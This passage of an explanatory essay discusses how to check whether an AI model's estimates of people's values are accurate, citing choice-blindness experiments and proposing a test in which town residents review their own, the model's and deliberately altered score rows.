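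Participants also rated four sets of AI-written answers by how much each sounded like them, without knowing where the answers came from. On a scale from 0 to 100 percent, answers based on their chats averaged 77 and answers based on their survey responses averaged 73. Answers written from random values averaged 51, and answers meant to express the opposite of their views averaged 35. The 51 is a more useful comparison for the 77 than the 35 is, because it measures how highly people rate vague, agreeable text that is unrelated to them. When participants compared unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the chart based on their own survey answers to the one based on the AI's answers.

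The model's explanations could also be too persuasive. One participant rated his concern for his country's security 5 out of 6, while the model gave it 2 because the subject had never come up. After reading the model's reasoning, he decided that it was right. It may have been, but it had taken the lack of any mention as a sign that he didn't care, and its fluent explanation led him to doubt his own answer.

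A more troubling finding is choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that their answers have been changed. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) describes an experiment in which 160 people in a Swedish park rated their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Some of the statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed reversed statements underneath. Someone who had agreed that large-scale e-mail monitoring by the government should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which were now reversed.

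Participants missed just over half of the reversals, and 69 percent accepted at least one. Independent raters, who did not know which answers the researchers had altered, judged that 53 percent of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with stronger opinions noticed reversals more often, but even when the original rating was 1 or 9, participants missed 31.4 percent of them.

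The effect can be larger when people have less at stake. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses and then justify their choices. On four trials each, the justification page showed the response they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91 percent of the swaps, probably partly because they could not see the two responses side by side and had to remember an unfamiliar text.

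These results don't prove that people have no real preferences, and Hall and colleagues hesitate to conclude that half the Swedish population has no opinions on prominent moral issues. The percentages also don't carry over directly to the town, because the participants believed they were looking at their own answers, and Ana might be more critical of a row that she knows came from a model. Still, her approval alone is weak evidence that the row is right.

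The remedy is to measure how often people approve a row that is wrong. The town would first have residents score the proposals themselves and then, some time later, randomly assign each of them to review one of three unlabelled rows:

- the scores they gave earlier
- the model's estimates
- an altered version of their earlier scores, for example with the clinic moved by 30 points

If 80 percent of residents approve their own earlier scores and 70 percent approve the altered ones, approval is weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose half of all rows are accurate. Learning that a resident approved a row would then raise the chance that it was accurate from 50 to only 53 percent (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7)). If 30 percent approved the altered rows, approval would raise the chance to 73 percent. The model does well if residents approve its scores about as often as their own and far more often than the altered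 ones.

The alteration has to resemble the model's usual mistakes. Participants in Yun and colleagues' study could generally spot the answers written to be their opposite, but they might not notice a clinic rated at 90 instead of 60. The town could try alterations of 10, 30 and 50 points to find out how large an error must be before most people object.

The review can also change the preferences it is supposed to check. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people's later choices and voting intentions moved towards answers researchers had falsely attributed to them. The town should therefore tell everyone who saw an altered row what it did, and use the scores they gave before the review.
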